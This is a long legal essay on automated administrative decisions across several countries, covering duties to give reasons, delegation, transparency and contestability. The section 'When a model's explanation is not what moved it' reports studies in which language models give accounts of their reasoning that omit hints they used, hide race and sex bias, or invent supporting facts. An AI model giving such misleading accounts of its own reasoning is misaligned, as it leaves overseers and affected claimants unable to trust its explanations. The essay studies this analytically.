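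A deeming clause could do more if judges treated the official's control as a real condition. If a department head cannot say which version of a program is running, or cannot stop it, the program is hardly under that person's control, and a court could refuse to treat its output as that person's decision. Legislators could also spell out the condition in the statute by making the named official responsible for the version tests and error limits suggested earlier. The British clause on benefits does a little of this by requiring an officer who is responsible for the computer's operation, but it does not say what that officer must do.

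### Keeping discretion for people

German legislators instead limited the kinds of decision that a computer may make alone. Section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, the federal Administrative Procedure Act, contains the rule mentioned earlier. It permits a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement.

Section 35a came into force in 2017, after a dispute much like the one in *Pintarich*. According to *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling, 2023), critics had argued since the 1950s that an official act needs a human will behind it. Their opponents replied that officials exercise their will when they choose to automate a procedure, so the results still belong to the authority. Ludwigs and Velling find this reply convincing, and section 35a confirms that fully automated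 decisions can exist. But the parliamentary committee that proposed the section accepted part of the critics' argument, reasoning that exercising discretion or judging an individual situation does require a human will.

Requiring a legal provision also means that lawmakers, not the agency that hopes to save money, choose which procedures are suitable for automation. Ludwigs and Velling add a practical reason for this. Once an agency has automated a procedure, every change in the law requires a change in the code, which can take considerable time, and only lawmakers should decide whether to accept that delay. They have accepted it for the public broadcasting fee. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcaster issue fully automated fee notices, again only where no discretion exists.

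Benefits come under a looser rule. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, explains that German tax and social law permit full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and that the administration chooses whether to automate. This weakens the idea that lawmakers choose which procedures to automate. Some of the protection then depends on how offices sort their files. Ludwigs and Velling mention that agencies in practice send some whole categories of cases, such as refusals of a benefit or permit, to an official. In the benefits-office case, all 200 daily refusals would then go to an official, while the program could still approve the other claims by itself.

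A ban on automated discretion also doesn't address relevant facts that a program isn't designed to collect. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, addressed this gap when it copied section 35a into state law. An authority there must consider relevant facts a person provides, even if the automatic procedure would not have picked them up. If a claimant writes in the margin that she was in hospital on the day of her appointment, she is entitled to have that considered, whether by a person or by software.

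French law is more permissive about what a program may decide but stricter about how the office must manage it. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law allowing administrative decisions about individuals to be based solely on an algorithm. They argued that officials would be giving up their power to assess each person's situation. They added that if a program learned and revised its own rules, officials would not even know which rules they had applied. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, rejected the challenge in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). It reasoned that officials were not giving up any power, because the law allowed a program to assess people only by rules and criteria that the responsible authority had defined in advance.

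The judges of the Conseil constitutionnel relied on three conditions in the law. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, explain its main features. People must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when it reconsiders the case. The program may not use sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions. The judges also held that the authority must understand the program and its changes well enough to explain to a person, in detail, how it treated their case. They concluded that an authority therefore may not base a decision solely on a program that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

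An English lawyer might object that defining all the criteria in advance itself gives up discretion. English officials may adopt a policy but must stay willing to listen to someone with something new to say. The French answer is the appeal, where an official has to look beyond the program. That protects only people who appeal, and a frightened or busy claimant may not.

It is also unclear how the French ruling applies to a model that learned its criteria from past cases but no longer changes. Such a model does not revise its own rules while in use, so the explicit ban does not cover it. But the office defined the criteria only in the limited sense of choosing the training data and approving the result, and the model may be impossible to explain in detail. On a strict reading, the office could not let it decide alone. An update that the supplier installs without the office's approval is easier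 to judge, because the office has lost the control that the French judges require.

### The circular that did not exist

Language models make it even harder to tell help from delegation, because officials mostly use them for drafting, which has always counted as help. The Supreme Court of Israel's *Appeal Petition/Administrative Claim 63194-08-25 Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026) concerned a boy in special education whose parents live apart. His father asked the city of Ramat Gan to provide school transport from the father's home. The city refused in May 2025, citing a Ministry of Education circular by number and date and quoting three of its sections. When the father's lawyer asked the ministry for a copy, the ministry replied that it knew of no such circular. The city had also cited court rulings for statements they did not contain.

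The father went to court, and in July 2025 the parties agreed on transport from his home, leaving only the legal costs in dispute. The city then cited another non-existent ruling in its papers on costs. When Vice President Noam Sohlberg asked the city about its use of AI, its reply contained yet another false citation. The city argued that any error was purely technical. The judges inferred from the invented references that the city had used AI without checking the output, and on 22 March 2026 they unanimously ordered it to pay 30,000 shekels in costs.

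Sohlberg accepted that officials may use AI to help them draft, as long as they check both the decision and the reasons for it. He described a decision that relies blindly on AI as arbitrary, because in effect nobody has exercised any discretion. He also thought that few people can tell when an orderly letter full of references rests on invented law, so those with the least knowledge and money are the most likely to accept it. For that reason he favoured stricter review by the courts and substantial remedies.

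Sohlberg called his remarks on officials' duties preliminary, since the appeal was only about costs. He wrote that Israeli law does not yet require authorities to disclose their use of AI, although he saw good sense in such a requirement. *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI*, published on the legal website law.co.il, goes further and counts transparency among the new duties.

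Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz agreed with the result but thought the fault might go beyond arbitrariness to the city's legal power to decide. An authority may not give up its discretion or delegate it without explicit permission. Using AI like a calculator, a database or a drafting tool is only assistance. But if the authority transfers the decision itself, she wrote, the centre of gravity of the judgement moves from the person to the tool, and in some cases this may amount to unlawful delegation. Citing American scholars, she added that the authority then also implicitly delegates to the private company that developed the tool.

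Her point about the supplier may prove the most important part of the judgment. How suspicious a claim must look before a program flags it, and whether paying the wrong person is worse than refusing the right one, are policy choices. If the supplier makes them while setting up the product, a company that voters can't remove has taken part of the official's discretion, and the contract may not mention this. Kanfi-Steinitz suggested that officials' involvement may therefore need to start when developers design and train the system. She also wanted the person using the system to have the competence and authority to reject its recommendations, since research shows that human supervision alone is a weak safeguard.

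Ramat Gan may not have delegated its decision, however. The city had already refused the father's request in September 2023 because the mother had custody. An official may have used the tool in 2025 to find support for that earlier conclusion. In that case, people made the decision and the tool produced made-up reasons for it, which fits Sohlberg's account better. Kanfi-Steinitz's analysis applies more naturally when an official adopts a score without looking further.

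### Asking whether the tool is any good

An official who does look further may still not know whether the score deserves any weight. The limits on full automation help little here, because a person formally takes the decision. In February 2026 the UK introduced safeguards for significant decisions taken solely by automated means, including a right to human intervention, but they do not apply if a human has been meaningfully involved, even if the AI strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty can fill this gap.

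The duty comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, which reached the House of Lords in 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had only a short time to select pupils for them. The education secretary thought this unworkable, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers, so his order was unlawful.

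Later judges have kept this duty of inquiry fairly light. As Huq explains, the authority decides what to investigate and how far. It does not break the law just because further inquiries would have been sensible. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, a test known as the *Wednesbury* standard. Judges have also held that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have good information.

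Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation must inquire into the tool as well as the facts of the case. The authority should find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is, and the more heavily it relies on the system, the more it should ask. This seems a natural extension of *Tameside*, because a minister who relied on an expert's report without knowing whether the expert was qualified would have trouble showing that the inquiry was reasonable.

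English judges have required something similar under equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, which had trialled facial-recognition software without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The judges found it understandable that the manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to check for bias. That ruling rests on a statutory equality duty, so it does not settle what *Tameside* requires for other kinds of error.

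According to Huq, Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that *Wednesbury* review is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that judges look more closely when it puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate because what an authority needs to know depends on the circumstances. If the authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability may be so central that deciding without it is irrational.

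A judge could adopt Huq's approach now, without changing the law. But it lets the authority decide how much to ask about the software, and an authority that asks very little creates very little evidence that could be used against it. A claimant would then have to prove, without any test results, that no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with those inquiries. Craig's standard would put more pressure on the authority to show what it had done.

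The difference could decide the benefits-office case, assuming that clerks sign the refusals after seeing the program's recommendation. The office could argue that it had no reason to investigate because the total number of refusals stayed steady after the update, and that might be enough under *Wednesbury*. A judge applying closer review could ask why the office had not tested the new version, which need not have taken long. Staff checking 20 refusals by hand would have found, on average, about one mistake before the update and about five after it.

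## The reasons a person is owed

Checking a sample of refusals may show a judge that the software has got worse, but a claimant still won't know why the office refused her. Legal systems differ on when officials must give her reasons. English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but judges impose one where fairness demands it. In 1993 the House of Lords required the home secretary to give life prisoners reasons for the minimum terms he set. German law requires reasons for most written decisions, but relaxes the requirement when an authority uses automatic equipment and the circumstances don't call for an explanation.

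Lawyers justify the duty to give reasons partly as a matter of respect. Someone who receives reasons can follow the argument and answer it, much as Sales says of the right to a hearing. Writing reasons also disciplines the official, who may discover that the evidence doesn't support a refusal. In 1999 the English Court of Appeal said of judges that "a requirement to give reasons concentrates the mind". Finally, claimants need reasons so they know what to challenge in a decision.

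Automation can weaken all of this even if the letters stay as long and polite as before. If a program drafts the refusal, officials don't have to explain it themselves, so they may not notice when the reasons are weak. The easiest part to test is whether the reasons help people challenge a decision. An overseer can give a wrongly refused claimant her letter and see whether she can find the mistake.

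### What an office can offer as a reason

The office might give her the rule it applied, for example that nobody living alone may earn more than €1,200 a month. It might give the facts it relied on, such as earnings of €1,820 in March. Together these make a legal reason, because she can check the figure and see whether the rule covers it.

If a machine-learning model scored her claim, the office might list the factors that affected the score, such as four changes of address in two years. That list explains what the program did, but it may not justify the refusal. The statute probably doesn't mention moving house, so an accurate account of the score could reveal that the office had no lawful ground for refusing her claim.

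An official or a language model might write an explanation after the program has refused the claim. The explanation can contain the right rule and the right facts, or neither, and the claimant can't tell which from the wording. The city of Ramat Gan's letter cited a nonexistent rule by number and date.

### How much a person must be able to check

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. In ruling out probation, the sentencing judge mentioned Loomis's results from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis was given the facts behind his score, but the program's developer, Northpointe, kept secret how it weighted them. He argued that he therefore could not challenge the program's accuracy.

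The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The report on Loomis listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other information undermined the score. But he could not find out how much a correction would change his score, and the two sides disagreed about how the program used his sex.

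The justices did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges must receive a written warning that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis's judge had given such reasons, and said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

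Requiring judges to give reasons that don't depend on the score is a sensible safeguard, but it is easy to satisfy. Nearly every criminal file contains a serious offence or a bad record, and a judge who was swayed by the score can cite those instead.

Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from the company SAS, which compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas applied an older rule that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to show any error.

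The district gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. No teacher could recalculate a score from that, and the union's expert could not do it even with much more access to the code. The district did not check SAS's results. It also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change every other teacher's score. Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers should have had a chance to test the samples themselves.

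Smith's ruling allowed only the teachers' procedural claim to go ahead. He dismissed their other claims, including one that the scores were irrational, because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. Education Week (2017) reported that the case settled that October. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the constitutional standard.

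The two cases are easier to reconcile than they appear. Loomis's score carried little or no weight, while Houston had made low scores an official ground for not renewing a contract. A person should be able to check more of a calculation when more depends on it. But an agency can always describe a score as one factor among many. Houston did, and Smith replied that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard the score.

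Even a calculation a person can follow may leave out the reason they need. Idaho sets a yearly care budget for each of roughly 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor records the person's needs on a form, and a program adds or subtracts a fixed sum for each answer. For one woman, the program started at $24,476.75, took off $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. People received copies of the form and the calculation.

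Yet Idaho's notices failed to explain why a budget had fallen since the previous year. An earlier decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho quotes a notice that said only in general terms that the department had calculated the person's budget from information about their needs. Judge Lynn Winmill rejected three versions in turn. On the third, an assessor could tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" a change without explaining how she had verified it. If a relative's remark had convinced her that a man could now dress himself, he would lose money without learning of the remark he had to disprove. In the court's 2016 decision in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Winmill drafted a sample form with a separate box for verified changes and a space to explain how they were verified.

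People had good cause to ask for reasons. The state had built the program from only 733 of 3,512 records, mostly because the others contained errors or gaps. Its own staff estimated that the program would give 10% to 15% of people too little. When officials still reconsidered budgets on request, they raised 62% of those they reviewed.

### Explaining what actually happened

European judges have asked whether the explanation a person receives is true. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score that showed very good credit. The explanation was clear but made no sense, because the phone company had refused her on the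 basis of an assessment that she could not pay.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which binds public bodies as well as companies. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation is required even when the system is complex. Sending CK a complicated formula or a description of every step would not have been enough, because she could not have understood it.

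The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. This suits a learned model well, because an office can change one fact, run the model again and report the new result without describing the model's inner workings. But several different changes might reverse a refusal, and the office may prefer to mention the least embarrassing one. A claimant who learns that she would have qualified if she were ten years younger has nothing she can correct, though she may have grounds for a discrimination claim.

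Under a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used a program to assign newly hired teachers to posts, and some were sent to provinces far from home without knowing why. *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A* (Desantis, 2019) discusses the first of three rulings that year by the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. The court treated the algorithm as an administrative act in computer form, so people must be able to know its rule and courts must be able to review it. The ministry has to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it. In December 2019 the court added that an algorithm should not be the only basis for a decision and must not discriminate.

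The Italian legal website Filodiritto calls these rulings a U-turn from earlier hostility to automated procedures. The judges had to work out the conditions largely by themselves because Italy then had no national legislation on algorithmic decisions by public bodies (Galetta and Pinotti, 2023). Lower courts have followed these rulings. Chambers' *Administrative Regional Court of Campania, Naples, Sec. III* describes a 2022 case in which an agency used an algorithm to recalculate a payment for farming in mountain areas and demanded some of the money back. The Naples court held that using an algorithm does not reduce the agency's duty to give reasons.

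Translating the formula works for the teacher-placement program because people at the ministry chose its rules. A model trained on past cases may contain no rule that anyone could translate, in which case the Luxembourg court's approach is more practical. An office can also combine the two approaches by stating the legal rule, identifying the data it used and showing what would have changed the outcome.

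The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice extended its reach in 2023 by treating a credit score as a decision in itself if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and also covers systems that support a human's decision. It gives people the right to ask the body that used the system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to listed high-risk uses, including eligibility for public benefits, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

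Article 86 is incomplete as an operational duty. It specifies who owes the explanation, and people can complain to a supervisory authority. But an office could describe the system's "role" in one vague sentence, and Article 86 is not on the Act's list of finable breaches, so the penalty depends on national law. The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Article 86 again does not cover the hand-coded calculator that refuses thousands of claims.

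### When the supplier keeps the method secret

Wisconsin responded to a trade secret by warning the judge about it. Smith, in Houston, thought that a school district could not use SAS's secrecy as an excuse, but he also saw no need to force SAS to publish its code. He wrote that if an agency can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the court should overturn the agency's policy and let the algorithm stay secret. The Italian Council of State was blunter in December 2019, saying that companies that supply tools for the exercise of public authority accept the transparency that comes with it.

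The Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake. Under the disclosure procedure, an expert can check whether the explanation is true, which CK could hardly have done alone, but she still has to trust what the expert reports. That may be acceptable for the exact weights in a credit score, but not for the conditions of a public benefit, because people have to be able to read the law that governs them.

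Idaho shows what can happen when an agency buys an assessment tool before settling who can see it. Assessors scored people's abilities in a booklet of about 20 pages, and a few points could change a person's budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at the questions and answers but not copy them, and hearing officers would not make the department produce the booklet at appeals. The publisher feared that the booklet would be copied, so Judge Winmill proposed disclosing only the necessary pages, under a confidentiality order.

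The state later agreed to replace its budget program and chose a new assessment method from a professional association. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), the claimants' lawyers asked that the user's manual, or certain information from it, be available on request in a way that respected copyright. The association refused, and when Judge Winmill ruled for the claimants, the association stopped working with Idaho. In the same court's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), he found the department in contempt because it still had no new program almost three years after the deadline. He acknowledged its serious efforts but ordered it to pay the claimants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. If the original contract had allowed claimants to see the scoring material, the dispute would have emerged before the state had spent years on the method.

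### When a model's explanation is not what moved it

A truthful explanation is harder to obtain from a language model. The model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, by predicting plausible words, and this does not give it a record of its calculations. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

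Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This looks more promising than an explanation written afterwards, but the reasoning often leaves out things that affected the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so an office can't assume that a more detailed explanation is more truthful.

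An experiment on job applications is closer to what governments do. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models CVs that differed only in names and other signs of race and sex. When realistic details about the employer were added, the models favoured Black and female candidates, by up to 12% in the rate of interview offers. Their written reasoning discussed skills and experience, with practically no sign of this bias. An official who read every explanation would have found nothing wrong, but comparing the results for the paired CVs revealed the bias.

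Other results are more encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models answered yes both times and invented facts to support each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in August 2025 with hints that were difficult to use. The models nearly always mentioned these hints because they had to work through them in writing.

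METR's finding is less reassuring for a benefits office than for a laboratory, because a model can react to a surname or a clumsy sentence without writing out its reasoning, and these are the influences that most worry a court. All four experiments also used models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages don't apply to a system that a government buys now. An office can still use the same method by changing one detail in a set of test claims, running each version several times, and comparing the results with the model's explanations.

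### Officials also explain themselves afterwards

Defenders of automation reply that human reasons are no better. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking people to explain their choice. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps straight away, and in many of the other cases they confidently explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. Similarly, a clerk who dislikes a claimant's manner may refuse the claim, cite missing documents, and sincerely believe that was the reason.

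Courts normally ask whether an official's stated reason is lawful and supported by the evidence, not what the official was actually thinking. A refusal based on the correct rule and correct facts can pass that test whoever wrote the letter. If a program refuses someone whose earnings really are above the limit, it hardly matters that a language model phrased the explanation.

The comparison between officials and models fails when there is cause to doubt the stated reason. In 2019 the US Supreme Court considered why the commerce secretary had added a citizenship question to the census. He said the justice department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Emails and other records showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it, and the Court rejected the explanation as contrived. In 1995 English judges refused to let a council replace the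 reasons in a letter to a homeless family with different ones that an officer later gave in court. People leave evidence of their motives, and they can be questioned under oath and punished for lying. A model asked again for its reasons may simply produce another plausible text.

A written reason also commits an official to some extent, because colleagues and claimants can point to it in the next similar case and demand the same treatment. A model's explanation of one refusal need not affect its next decision.

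But hidden influences are easier to detect in software than in people. If an office has kept the original data and the version of the program it used, it can run a case again with a different surname on the form and see whether the decision changes. It can't do this with a clerk, who can't forget the file on request. Offices will only detect these influences if they run such tests.

### Two refusal letters

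Suppose that, since the update in the benefits-office case, the program adds an employer's corrected wage report to the original one when it should replace it. Ms Novak, who lives alone, is one of the people it has wrongly refused. She might receive this letter:

> Dear Ms Novak,
>
> We have assessed your claim for income support. We considered all the information available to us, including your personal circumstances and data from other organisations, and found that you do not meet the conditions for payment. We use an automated system so that we treat all claims consistently. If you disagree with this decision, you have one month to ask us to review it.

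Everything in the letter may be accurate, but Ms Novak still can't tell whether the problem is her earnings, her savings or her address, so she would have to send evidence about all three or give up. To produce the letter, the office needs only her name and the word "refused" from the system. It could send the same text to all 200 people it refuses that day, including the 150 it was right to refuse.

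A more useful letter would be hardly any longer:

> Dear Ms Novak,
>
> We have refused your claim for income support because our records show that you earned €1,820 in March. The limit for someone living alone is €1,200 (regulation 12).
>
> We counted two payments from Harbour Cleaning: €910 reported on 28 March and €910 reported on 31 March. If you received only one of them, your earnings were below the limit and you would qualify, as you meet the other conditions.
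>
> A computer program made this decision and no member of staff checked it. If a payment is wrong, you can send us your March payslip or bank statement within one month and a member of staff will decide your claim again.

Ms Novak knows that her employer paid her once, so she can find the mistake in a minute without understanding software. To write this letter, the office needs a system that saves each figure with its source and date, links each reason for refusal to the regulation, and keeps the version of the program that decided the claim. The system must also rerun the claim without the second payment before the office promises that she would qualify. A language model may turn these details into readable sentences, but every detail must come from the saved record. Someone should then check the figures in a sample of letters against the records.

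A learned score would make the second letter much harder to write. The office could tell Ms Novak that her four changes of address had pushed her over a risk threshold, and that with one change she would have stayed below it. She could check the addresses, but she would find no condition of the benefit that she had failed to meet. An office should therefore use such a score only to choose claims for a closer look. If an official then finds undeclared earnings, the letter can give those as the reason and mention that a score prompted the check. If the official finds nothing, the office has no reason to give and must pay the claim.

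## The right to contest a decision before a human

The second letter lets Ms Novak find the mistake, but she still needs somebody to look at her payslip and reverse the refusal. Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision before someone with the power to change it.

The right to contest a decision before a human has several parts. She needs notice of the decision in time to act. She must be able to see the case against her, here the record of two payments from Harbour Cleaning, and respond with evidence of her own. Whoever hears her must be able to reach a different result. If she wins, there must be a remedy, which for her means the missing money, preferably before she falls behind with the rent. One missing part can make the others useless, as when the employee conducting the hearing can't change what the computer has recorded.

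### How much procedure is enough

Letting people contest decisions before a human costs money, so courts have to decide how much process an office must provide. The US Constitution forbids government to take a person's property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court treats benefits as property when a statute entitles people to them. In 1970 the Court required officials to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it set out a general test.

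George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing before the payments stopped, but he wanted to appear in person. The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of adding to it, and the cost to the public. It ruled against him six to two, reasoning that disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on poverty, and that officials could assess medical reports on paper. He could also have a full hearing afterwards and receive back pay if he won. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home and furniture and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

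The two sides disagreed about how often officials made mistakes. Hearings reversed 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed, but the reversal rate was 3.3% by the broadest count.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation undermines this test. Many systems kept no record of the rules they had applied, so officials could not give proper notice, and hearing officers tended to trust the computer. The test also assumes that an extra safeguard costs about the same each time an agency provides it. Paying an expert to inspect the code looks far too expensive for one food stamp claim, but the expert may find a fault that affects thousands of people.

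Citron's broader objection was that software blurs two kinds of government action. Under American law, people usually get a hearing when an official decides their individual case, and the public gets to comment when an agency makes a general rule. A programmer who mistranslates a rule into code changes it for everyone, and neither safeguard applies. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into a benefits system between 2004 and 2007, which led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Citron wanted systems to keep audit trails, hearing officers to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer, and agencies to test their software publicly.

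Her point about cost is a criticism of how judges apply *Mathews* more than of the test itself, because the test lets a judge count everyone a fault affects. In the benefits-office case, a €10,000 inspection would be absurd if it settled only Ms Novak's claim, but the office wrongly refuses 50 people a day, so over 20 working days the inspection would cost €10 for each of them. A judge who hears only from Ms Novak may not make that calculation.

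### Europe's rule against decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies whether or not the person invokes it. The ban does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

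Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that only two of Article 22's exceptions, contract and consent, explicitly let people contest the decision with a human. Neither is much use to a benefits office, which has no contract with claimants and can't get freely given consent from people who need the money. Governments therefore rely mainly on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which requires only "suitable measures" to protect people and leaves legislators to choose them. The French right of appeal to the administration is one such measure. Article 22 thus guarantees people less protection from automated decisions by public bodies than its opening words suggest.

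An office can also evade a rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means by adding a human signature. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

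The same reasoning would apply to a tax office that sends risk scores to a benefits office, if the benefits clerks nearly always follow the scores. But a claimant sees only her own refusal. To prove that the clerks draw strongly on the scores, she would need to know what they did in hundreds of other cases.

The biggest penalty for breaking Article 22 went to a company, Uber. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR fine so far, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were flagged for suspected fraud, for instance because they had taken unnecessary detours. While suspended, they could not earn anything from Uber. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint,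 says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that there was no human intervention at all.

Uber says its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. It denies the regulator's finding that software also permanently closed some accounts. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

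Even if Uber is right about its reviews, they may not make its decisions lawful, because under Article 22 a later review is a safeguard for decisions that fall within an exception and doesn't by itself lift the ban. The delay matters to anyone who lives from week to week, since a driver who wins a dispute after ten days has still gone ten days without that income. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, a human who routinely approves the system's recommendation is also unlikely to be a sufficient safeguard.

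The case also took a long time. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights organisation, complained on the drivers' behalf in 2020 about suspensions that began in 2018. The drivers receive none of the fine, but Reuters reports that a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them.

### Britain's safeguards and their gap

Britain has largely replaced the prohibition with conditional permission, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. As Samiul Huq explains, the safeguards in force since 5 February 2026 include rights to receive information about a solely automated decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights cover most parts of contestability, but the Act that created them doesn't specify how quickly the human must act or whether a person keeps their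 payments in the meantime.

A clerk's meaningful involvement in a decision already gives the claimant what the right to human intervention would provide, but it doesn't give her any information or let her say anything. Excluding such decisions therefore leaves her without the rights to information and to contest. The clerk may have read the whole file carefully and seen the same duplicated payment as the program. The claimant also can't tell from the letter how involved the clerk was, so she may not know whether she has these rights. Lawmakers could have avoided this by granting both rights whenever software materially influences a decision, whoever signs it.

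In Britain the gap matters less for benefit decisions than for many others. Someone refused a benefit can usually ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal, no matter how the department reached its decision. But someone whom a program selects for a fraud investigation usually can't appeal the selection to a tribunal. If an official was meaningfully involved in the selection, the person may have to rely on a complaint or on judicial review, which is expensive and in which the judge doesn't normally decide whether the selection was right.

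### An appeal that could hear nothing new

South Africa went further than most countries in putting a benefit and its appeals online. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 with very little income. From April 2022, people could apply only online. Software then checked their claims against government databases and their bank accounts. Anyone it refused had 90 days to appeal, again online, and could not submit evidence they had left out of the application.

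The bank check compared the month's deposits with an income limit of R624. Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit could be a temporary loan or money held for someone else. Suppose a woman's sister sends her R700 to buy school shoes for a nephew. The program counts it as income and refuses the grant. She would be notified and could appeal to a tribunal, but she would have no real chance to respond, because the application form had no place for a note explaining the deposit and the appeal could not consider one.

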